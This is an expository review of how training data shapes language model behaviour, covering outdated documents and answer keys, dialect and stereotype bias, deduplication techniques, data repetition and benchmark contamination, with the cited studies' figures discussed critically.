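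The experiment included only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then added one short document that gave its year and the old recommendation. With no instruction about how to use the document, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 of its 53 correct medical answers (30%), and Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). When the prompt told the models to follow the document over any conflicting prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%.

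GPT-5.5, a stronger model, lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. It's unclear from the results whether GPT-5.5's prompt included the instruction to follow the document, so its 89% loss in medicine isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 37%. The documents were also very short. A real guideline would usually contain more clues to its age, and a real search might return a newer document beside it.

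Teaching models to distrust documents would be a poor fix. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current recommendation instead, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models need to follow current documents and disregard outdated ones, which requires distinguishing between them.

A further test examined whether dates are enough to tell them apart. For 50 reversals, the researchers kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. They measured

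G = R(valid) − R(expired)

where R is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer, first for a date when the guidance still applied and then for a later one. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the change of date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
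| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When it also included the date the guidance stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50. The models had only two answers to choose from, so they could get the new one by rejecting the old one. On an open question, a model may reject the expired guidance and still fail to give what replaced it.

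The right fix for this cause is to check whether a document still applies before the model uses it. Sorting by date is a simple approximation. The researchers ranked documents by a score that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, plus a small bonus for wording that marks a replacement. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers lost fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on legal questions, it fell from 64% to 54%. When the dates were missing, the benefit was small, and when they were wrong, the system never put the current document first. Even an accurate publication date doesn't show whether a document still applies, since a 40-year-old law may still be in force. A record of when each document took effect and what replaced it would be more useful.

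### Which answers to check

Looking up every answer takes time and can introduce errors from old documents, so it would help to know which answers are likely to be out of date. A model's confidence is a poor guide to this. Elbadry and colleagues asked six models with up to 9 billion parameters about 1,342 facts, such as who coached a team or owned a company, and tested how well various methods could identify facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gets 0.5. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of error scored 0.49 to 0.56.

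A simple formula did better without looking at the model's answer at all:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is the number of times per year that the position changed hands before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If a club used to change its coach every two years, the estimated chance that the coach has changed by two years after the cutoff is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 2), or 63%. The formula scored 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff.

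A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where one answer in five was checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. A model has no information about changes made after its training, so the classifier presumably relies on indirect signs, such as how old the model's information about the fact is. The classifier requires access to the model's internals.

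Nobody has a comparable detector for facts that the model has learned but doesn't favour. When Hossain and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise conflicts from internal activity, it scored only 0.47 to 0.66. A list of known conflicts from one model would not help much with another, because only 6 of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in any of the four models caused one in all four. To tell whether a fact is missing or just not favoured, a tester has to ask again in a different way, as in a re-elicitation test.

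### Outdated answer keys

A model's correct answer can be marked wrong because the test's answer key is out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five widely used tests of factual knowledge against answers they found online in July 2025. One of the tests, SelfAware, released in 2023, still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Depending on the test, 24% to 64% of the questions whose answers can change over time had outdated answers. The shares of all questions are lower, because many have permanent answers. The online search also made mistakes, with about 90% of a hand-checked sample judged accurate.

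A model that gives the current answer to such a question is marked wrong. This happened on up to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, with the highest rate for GPT-4o mini. The researchers had also used GPT-4o mini to extract the current answers from web pages, so some of its answers may have matched its own extraction errors. Among models not used in the search, the highest rate was about 20%.

Old passages in a test can lead a model to give more outdated answers. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, provides a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. With the passages, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts. A developer who used the test to choose between the two setups could choose the one that gives more outdated answers. Updating the key would solve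 the problem only for a while, whereas a question that names its date, such as which country had the most people in 2020, keeps the same right answer.

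## Social bias

Researchers use "social bias" for at least three problems: skewed coverage of groups in the corpus, stereotyped associations between a group and a trait, and unequal performance. Unequal performance means that a model does the same task less well for some people, for example because they write in a dialect that is rare in its corpus. Fixing one problem may not reduce the others.

Anyone with the corpus can measure coverage by counting. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Deas and colleagues which found that African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in this dialect.

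The other two problems, stereotyping and unequal performance, show up only in a model's behaviour. Testers look for stereotypes by changing the group or the dialect while keeping the content the same. They check for unequal performance by comparing the model's accuracy on the same task in two dialects.

### How bias scores change during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 780 saved versions of open models, from before the first training step to the end of post-training. One of its two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length. The other test, StereoSet, has 2,106 items and works similarly.

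These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters that went through a mid-training stage between its main pretraining run and post-training:

| Type of bias | Untrained | After 0.5% of pretraining | After 7% of pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 46% | 55% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Gender | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% | 66% |
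| Race | 53% | 56% | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Religion | 21% | 34% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Social class | 47% | 68% | 63% | 69% | 71% |

Most of the rise came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. Post-training did not change the overall score, although the scores for gender and race moved a few points in opposite directions.

The untrained model scored 21% on religion. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so once each sentence's score is adjusted for length in bytes, the model should favour sentences with long words that count as single tokens. "Christian" is longer than "Muslim" or "Jewish", which may explain the low score. So 50% isn't a neutral point for every type of bias. The religion score more than doubled during training, to 44%, so a final score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily show a preference against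 stereotypes.

### Counting words that occur together

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes in the same way as the rest of the language, from which words tend to occur together. They measured this in samples of the models' own training corpora with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u is the group word, v is the trait word, and P(u, v) reflects how often v occurs within 40 words of u. A higher value means the two words occur near each other more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. For each test item, the team subtracted the opposite trait's value from the stereotyped trait's value.

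One item describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. Suppose "lazy" appears 100,000 times in a corpus, 300 of them near a mention of Italy, and "diligent" appears 50,000 times, 50 of them near a mention of Italy. Italy is then mentioned near 0.3% of the uses of "lazy" and 0.1% of the uses of "diligent", so the difference in PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, in favour of the stereotype.

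A simple correlation between these differences and the model's preferences could mislead, because word frequency and sentence length also affect the probabilities. The team therefore ranked the items by PMI difference and by model bias, then used regression to remove from each ranking whatever frequency and length could predict. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between the remainders, was absent in untrained models. From 2,000 training steps onward, it was positive and statistically significant on both tests and in both models examined, and post-training largely preserved it.

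This fits the view that bias comes from the data, but it doesn't prove that the co-occurrences caused the bias, because nobody changed the word counts and retrained the model. People who write web pages and people who write test sentences know the same stereotypes. Pages that put "Italy" near "lazy" may also contain jokes and stories that convey the stereotype without using either word. Pages that refute a stereotype also add to the count in the same way as pages that repeat it.

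The team also found correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between the overall CrowS-Pairs score and a measure of language ability across checkpoints. These correlations add little evidence, since any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly.

### Different corpora, similar scores

Controlled retraining is a better test of cause. Yahia and colleagues scored the 1-billion-parameter models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 different corpora. Overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet.

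Chance may explain much of this spread. Ten models with 410 million parameters, trained on one corpus with different random seeds, scored from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. If chance affects the larger models equally, it accounts for about half of the variance between corpora on each test. Scores for single types of bias are even less stable. The score for physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, though this is a difference of only 14 pairs out of 72.

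The 25 corpora draw heavily on the same web text, so comparing them can't reveal the effect of stereotypes they all contain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the corpus hardly matters.

Filtering for quality can move the scores in either direction. This table gives the change in percentage points after filtering:

| Starting corpus | Text kept | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
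| Falcon+CC | Top 10% by a general quality classifier | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% by a general quality classifier | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% by a classifier for educational text | −3.8 | −1.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 3% by a classifier for educational text | −7.2 | −2.0 |

Two runs on the same corpus typically differ by a point or two on CrowS-Pairs, so the 7-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.7-point rise is less certain.

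Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, found stronger signs that filtering can raise bias. They compared 131 models that match images with captions, covering 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. The dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and the architecture made little difference. Models tended to be more biased when developers had filtered their training datasets with sophisticated methods to improve performance.

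These were finished models from several projects, so they differed in other ways too. The tests also included harmless associations, such as whether the model treats flowers as more pleasant than insects. A filter that strengthens such associations may also strengthen stereotypes.

### What training choices add

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. To fix bias through the data alone, developers would have to know in advance which characteristics matter and label them throughout the dataset, along with any proxies for them, such as dialect for race. Hooker argues that this is rarely feasible with real datasets, whereas developers can always reconsider how they train the model.

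One such choice is differentially private training, which protects the people whose data a model learns from by limiting how much any single example can change the model and by adding random noise. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that this training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. For example, a gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. When a group has few examples, each one has to change the model more for the model to learn the group well, and the method limits that change.

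Hooker makes a similar argument about stopping training early and about compression, which shrinks a trained model so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Models tend to learn rare features late, so stopping early does the most harm to groups with those features.

Hooker's examples mainly concern unequal performance rather than stereotypes. In most of them, the training choice widens a gap that began with skewed data coverage, so either better coverage or a different training method could reduce the harm. Hooker accepts this and describes the overall harm as a product of the data and the design.

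The evidence that training choices produce stereotypes is weaker. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment by Rickman, who changed only the gendered words in 617 long-term care records and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The article attributes the contrast to Gemma's training choices. But Gemma and Llama 3 also learned from different corpora, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training choices from the effect of training data.

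Post-training, in which developers often use a reward model to score answers, may add its own bias. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American English text and tended to steer conversations toward standard English.

### The same tweet in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, kept each model fixed and changed the prompt. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of various adjectives as the next word.

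The researchers tested 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early model families linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

In another experiment, the models judged hypothetical defendants using only a tweet by the defendant as evidence. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

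A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so the rates mean little on their own. But the dialect shouldn't change them. These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets whose content differed between dialects, so topic may account for part of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave broadly consistent results.

When researchers named African Americans in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of test but found negative associations in every model it tested, even when the prompt named the group.

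*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. All three date from 2024 but are newer than the models in the 2024 study. The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. They still rated the tweets in African American English more negatively, and the gap was larger when both tweets in a pair appeared in one prompt.

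Two tweets with the same meaning differ in little besides dialect. A prompt that asks a model to compare them may therefore encourage it to treat dialect as a reason for different ratings. Applicants' texts also differ in content, so the gap could be smaller when a model ranks real people.

Telling the models each tweet's dialect widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier result, but the earlier study named a racial group rather than a dialect. Post-training may discourage negative statements about African Americans without affecting what the model associates with the name of a dialect.

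### Why a bias in some prompts can still come from the data

The model's weights are the same whichever dialect the user writes in, and a prompt can only bring out associations that the model has already learned. Hofmann and colleagues point to "mock ebonics", text that parodies African American English, as one way web corpora carry stereotypes about its speakers. A model could learn from such text to expect "lazy" after a tweet in the dialect, and the association would stay hidden whenever the prompt was in standard English.

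They also suggest why naming the group produces a better answer. Developers filter out openly racist text and use human feedback to discourage racist answers, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. So post-training would correct the associations people usually test for and leave the others unchanged.

This explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because Hofmann and colleagues didn't retrain a model without the parodies and other stereotyped text. The two-by-two comparison could test it. If the gap between dialects disappeared in a model trained without such text, the data would be a cause, even though the gap had appeared only with certain prompts.

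### Stereotype or unfamiliar dialect?

Hofmann and colleagues found three reasons to doubt that models stereotype speakers of African American English because the models process the dialect poorly. Such a failure would be a runtime mismatch, like the poorer results of models fine-tuned on one group of users and tested on another. First, larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, but had stronger hidden stereotypes about its speakers. Second, tests with Appalachian English and noisy text did not support a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling. Third, tweets with more features of African American English produced stronger stereotypes.

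Poor performance on a dialect is a separate problem from prejudice against its speakers. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues in which models distorted the sentiment of text in African American English and failed to reply appropriately. Training on more text in the dialect should help, but it matters who wrote the text, because parodies could make a model better at reading the dialect and also more prejudiced against the people who use it.

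### What each repair achieves

The available results use different measures, so they show whether each repair changed what it targeted, but not which repair is best. In the first two rows of this table, the word's frequency before the change is set to 100. Favourability is scored from −2 to 2.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the corpus | "Terrorist" in sentences about Arab people | 100 | 46 |
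| Rebalancing the corpus | "Supremacist" in sentences about white people | 100 | 19 |
| Post-training OLMo 2 1B | Stereotyped sentence preferred | 59.8% | 59.7% |
| Human feedback, GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | Favourability of traits when the prompt names the group | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Human feedback, GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | Favourability of traits when only the dialect differs | −1.1 | −1.0 |

The rebalancing figures come from Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They searched sentences from Common Crawl for 97 words that can describe a group, and trained a classifier to discard sentences that used the word in another sense, such as "blind" in "blind date". A second classifier sorted the remaining sentences by whether they described the group positively, neutrally or negatively. More than 20% of the sentences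 about white people were negative. The team then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group.

Favourable associations remained, and "generosity" became slightly more common in sentences about Arab people. But Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered corpus, so the reductions apply only to the corpus itself. The method can also remove accurate text. One sentence they give as an example for removal is from a news report about three white men who made racist comments while assaulting someone. Removing many such reports would leave a model with less information about racist violence.

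Filtering DCLM-Baseline to its most educational 3% lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, one of the largest effects among the repairs with results from trained models. However, it lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points, and it requires discarding 97% of the text.

Human feedback made a clear difference when the prompt named the group, but the change for dialect was small and not statistically significant. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are successive commercial models, so feedback may not be the only difference between them.

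Yahia and colleagues examined the internal activity of smaller models to see what post-training changes. They added noise to the model's representation of the word for the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activity at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the version of the model before post-training restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to leave the learned association in place.

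The researchers conclude that effective repairs have to happen during pretraining. Their results support this for the post-training they examined, but that training wasn't designed to remove these particular stereotypes. Kondapally and colleagues tried a more targeted method, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time.

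Prompts that instructed the models to avoid bias reduced the gap in most cases, but the results changed with the wording and from run to run. Fine-tuning was more reliable, but its gains did not consistently carry over to prompts that showed both tweets together. An employer who plans to rank applicants with a model should therefore test it on direct comparisons, since a small gap in separate ratings may widen when two applicants appear in the same prompt.

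## Duplicated text

A model trains on each copy of a page during pretraining, so it may nearly memorize a page with many copies and later reproduce it word for word. The copies also use up training that could have gone to other text.

Duplicates take several forms. Many websites carry the same software licence word for word. Near copies often come from templates. For example, the web corpus C4 contains two travel adverts that differ only in details such as the country, the airports and the months. Developers also repeat good text on purpose by making several passes over it, as with Wikipedia in the Pile. Separate pages that state the same fact in their own words are not duplicates in this sense, and they generally help a model learn the fact.

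### How software finds copies

C4 contains about 360 million documents, which makes 65 quadrillion possible pairs, too many to compare one by one. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduces two tools that find duplicates without comparing every pair.

One tool finds long passages that match exactly. It joins all the documents into a single sequence and sorts every suffix, meaning the text from a given position to the end, into alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The string "ana" occurs twice, and the two suffixes that begin with it are next to each other. Repeated passages in a corpus end up side by side in the same way, so the tool can find them all in one scan. When two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the tool deletes the run from one of them.

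The other tool finds documents that are similar overall. It treats each document as the set of its five-token sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents:

J = (number of sequences in both) / (number of sequences in either)

If two documents have 100 sequences each and share 80, J is 80/120, or 0.67. To avoid calculating J for every pair, the software uses a hash function to assign each sequence an effectively random number, then keeps the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number, and a fraction J of those sequences appear in both documents, so the two documents' smallest numbers match with probability J.

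Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such values per document, in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if they agree on all 20 values in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents are selected as candidates is over 99% when their Jaccard similarity is 0.8, 30% when it is 0.7 and under 2% when it is 0.6. The software then compares each candidate pair token by token. It counts the two documents as duplicates if the number of edits needed to turn one into the other is less than 20% of the longer document's length.

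### What removal achieves

In C4, deduplication tools marked 3% of documents as near copies and 7% of tokens as part of a repeated passage. One 61-word passage about wedding design appeared 61,036 times, although C4's builders had already removed identical paragraphs.

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. For the model trained for one pass over the original corpus, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in sequences of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The share was 0.19% for the model trained with near copies removed and 0.14% for the model trained with exact duplicate passages removed. The models trained on cleaned data were no worse at predicting ordinary text.

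Deduplication can miss some copies. Models trained on the deduplicated C4 still reproduced text that had been common in the original more often than text that had appeared once. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that software fast enough for such a large corpus will always miss some copies. Deduplication can also do harm. Credits to an author often repeat across pages, so deleting repeated passages may remove the credit and leave the text. Removing copies of new pages that were included deliberately can make a model more outdated.

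Newer models still memorise text. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model reproduced the rest of the text exactly for 21% of the problems.

### How many repeats are harmless

Early experiments suggested that even a little repetition could substantially harm a model's performance. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each, with 90% fresh text and 10% copies of a small sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as poorly as one half its size, a larger drop than losing a tenth of the fresh text would normally cause.

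Repeating the sample either a few times or a very large number of times did little harm. Intermediate numbers of repeats gave the worst results. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range the model could memorise the sample but needed much of its capacity to do so.

Repeated training data especially damaged models' ability to copy from the prompt. One test measured how well models predicted a text made of one *Harry Potter* paragraph repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, though their general performance matched that of models at most 15% smaller. A user who saw a model ignore part of a prompt would be unlikely to suspect duplicated web pages in its training data.

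The team predicted by extrapolation that only two passes would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This prediction assumed that larger models would still train on 100 billion tokens, but developers now use trillions. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a number of repeats that is safe for a small model is probably safe for a larger one if both train on the same number of tokens per parameter.

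Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, studied repeated passes over a whole corpus. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and fitted several formulas to the results. The simplest is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵝ + P × R × N/U

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. The other symbols are fitted constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by too little training. Extra passes reduce the third term as fresh text would, but they increase the last term, which is larger for big models with little unique text. In an earlier formula, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the benefit of extra passes fades to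 zero, but extra passes never increase the loss.

Repeating data affects how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and passes over the data. On 250 million unique tokens, a 280-million-parameter model trained for 12 passes reached a perplexity of 25.3, while a 700-million-parameter model trained for 5 passes reached 22.9. In three such comparisons, 3 to 5 passes worked best. Stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%.

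Other experiments give much higher limits. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that 59 passes over 100 million tokens were best for a 146-million-parameter model, whether or not the team had removed duplicates first. That experiment fixed the model's size and measured when extra passes stopped helping, whereas Lovelace and colleagues also considered spending the computation on a larger model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models tolerated 64 passes over their fine-tuning data.

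*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when developers mix a small specialist corpus into general text, the best number of times to repeat it rises with the total amount of training and falls with the size of the corpus. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that very small corpora could cause overfitting even when they made up only 0.1% of the training text. In a run of 200 billion tokens, that is about 67 passes over a corpus of 3 million tokens.

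### When the test is in the corpus

Benchmark contamination is duplication between the training corpus and a test. It may not make any answer worse, but it can hide a runtime mismatch. Suppose a model solves 40% of new logic puzzles and 95% of those it has trained on. If half the puzzles in a test are in its training corpus, the model scores 67.5% on the test but still solves only 40% of a user's new puzzles.

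*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on duplicated text from training on many similar problems. A model trained on three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one trained on 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports a search for "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. These are training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Software picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

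The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure is less certain because a problem counts if the judge accepts any one of several hundred candidates. Even a false-alarm rate well below 1% could therefore inflate the figure. False alarms matter much less for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

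Standard filters look for shared strings of text and missed nearly all of these duplicates. For CodeForces, the best single filter removed 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 11%. For MBPP, all the filters together removed only 0.6%.

To measure the effect on scores, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of half the questions in a test and then tested it on both halves. They also used a related test as a control. The control for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, was a set of detective puzzles, and the control for MBPP was another set of Python exercises.

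| Test and fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66% | 28% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46% | 55% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions without duplicates, so it had learned something about that kind of question rather than just the answers. Fine-tuning on texts that were only close in meaning barely helped. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow generalisation because it did not extend to the detective puzzles. However, the model scored close to chance on those puzzles throughout, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. On MBPP, the gain from semantic duplicates did extend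 to the related test. Some of the improvement may also have come from imitating the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that wrote the worked solutions.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The team estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and three more on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones on the other 125 problems. For Olmo 3, about 6 of those points came from a late decline in the clean model's score, but the clean versions of the two Qwen models had improved. The number of duplicates per problem was realistic, but duplicating 125 problems at once meant that 5% of the training set resembled the test.

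Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data. If customers need short Python functions, a model trained on thousands of them is more useful, however it got its score. The score is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence of how well the model performs on tasks it wasn't trained on.

### The dispute over Qwen models

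Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards were random. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether contamination explained this result. Another team found that test problems had leaked into Qwen's training data and argued that this was the main reason for the improvement.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They included tasks from KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark for which they found no sign of leakage. In the table, "completed" is the share of problems that a model finished word for word when given the first 60% of each, and the other columns give accuracy.

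| Model and test | Completed | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 21% | 41% | 58% | 71% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 4% | 33% | 27% | 39% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | 0% | 27% | 54% | 82% |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 0% | 60% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

Random rewards helped on the Operation tasks, so leakage isn't necessary for the effect. Wu and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the model can already solve a task in some attempts. If it can, almost any training may bring the ability out.

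Their results don't rule out leakage as part of the explanation for mathematics. The completion test detects only text that a model can reproduce exactly, so it would miss training on reworded problems. Answer format may be another, simpler cause. Rewarding Qwen only for the format of its answers raised its MATH-500 score to 55%, nearly as high as random rewards did, but raised its Operation score only to 37%, so format can't explain everything.

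### Why detection is unreliable

Anyone can search a public corpus for test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The developers have since corrected the mistake. If the corpus is closed, outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on models whose training data was at least partly known. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

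One method compares the probabilities a model gives to questions suspected of being in its training data with those it gives to similar questions that were not in the data. It worked well when the two sets were random samples of the same text. But it falsely flagged the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as part of the training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these questions differ from the benchmarks' test questions in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the false results.

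Another method generates artificial text for the comparison, so it doesn't need unseen questions. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, its artificial text was easy to tell from real text, and the method got 12 of 32 results right. With far more documents, it got 23 right. On OLMo 2, it was right in 13 of the 15 tests it could run, but always reporting no exposure would have been right in 12.

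The remaining method puts another question from the same benchmark into the prompt. This usually helps a model predict unfamiliar text, so a drop in confidence counts as a sign that the model saw the text in training. On average, the method could separate broad types of training data, but it gave similar scores to the seen and unseen parts of the same dataset.

Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten detectors on reasoning models that had trained on test questions, and almost all did little better than chance.

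### New and altered questions

Testers can avoid some of these problems by changing the questions. If a model solves a school mathematics problem but fails when only the numbers change, it may have memorised the answer. The new numbers have to keep the problem equally hard, because harder arithmetic can also make a model fail.

Rewording is harder to interpret because it can make a question unfamiliar or ambiguous. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, which they treat as evidence of memorisation.

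This is weak evidence. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original four-option questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The paper also gives the average fall in accuracy as 7 points when it compares models and 11.5 when it compares subjects. Rewriting questions known to be absent from the corpus would be a useful check. If accuracy fell as far on those, the new wording would explain the fall better than memorisation.

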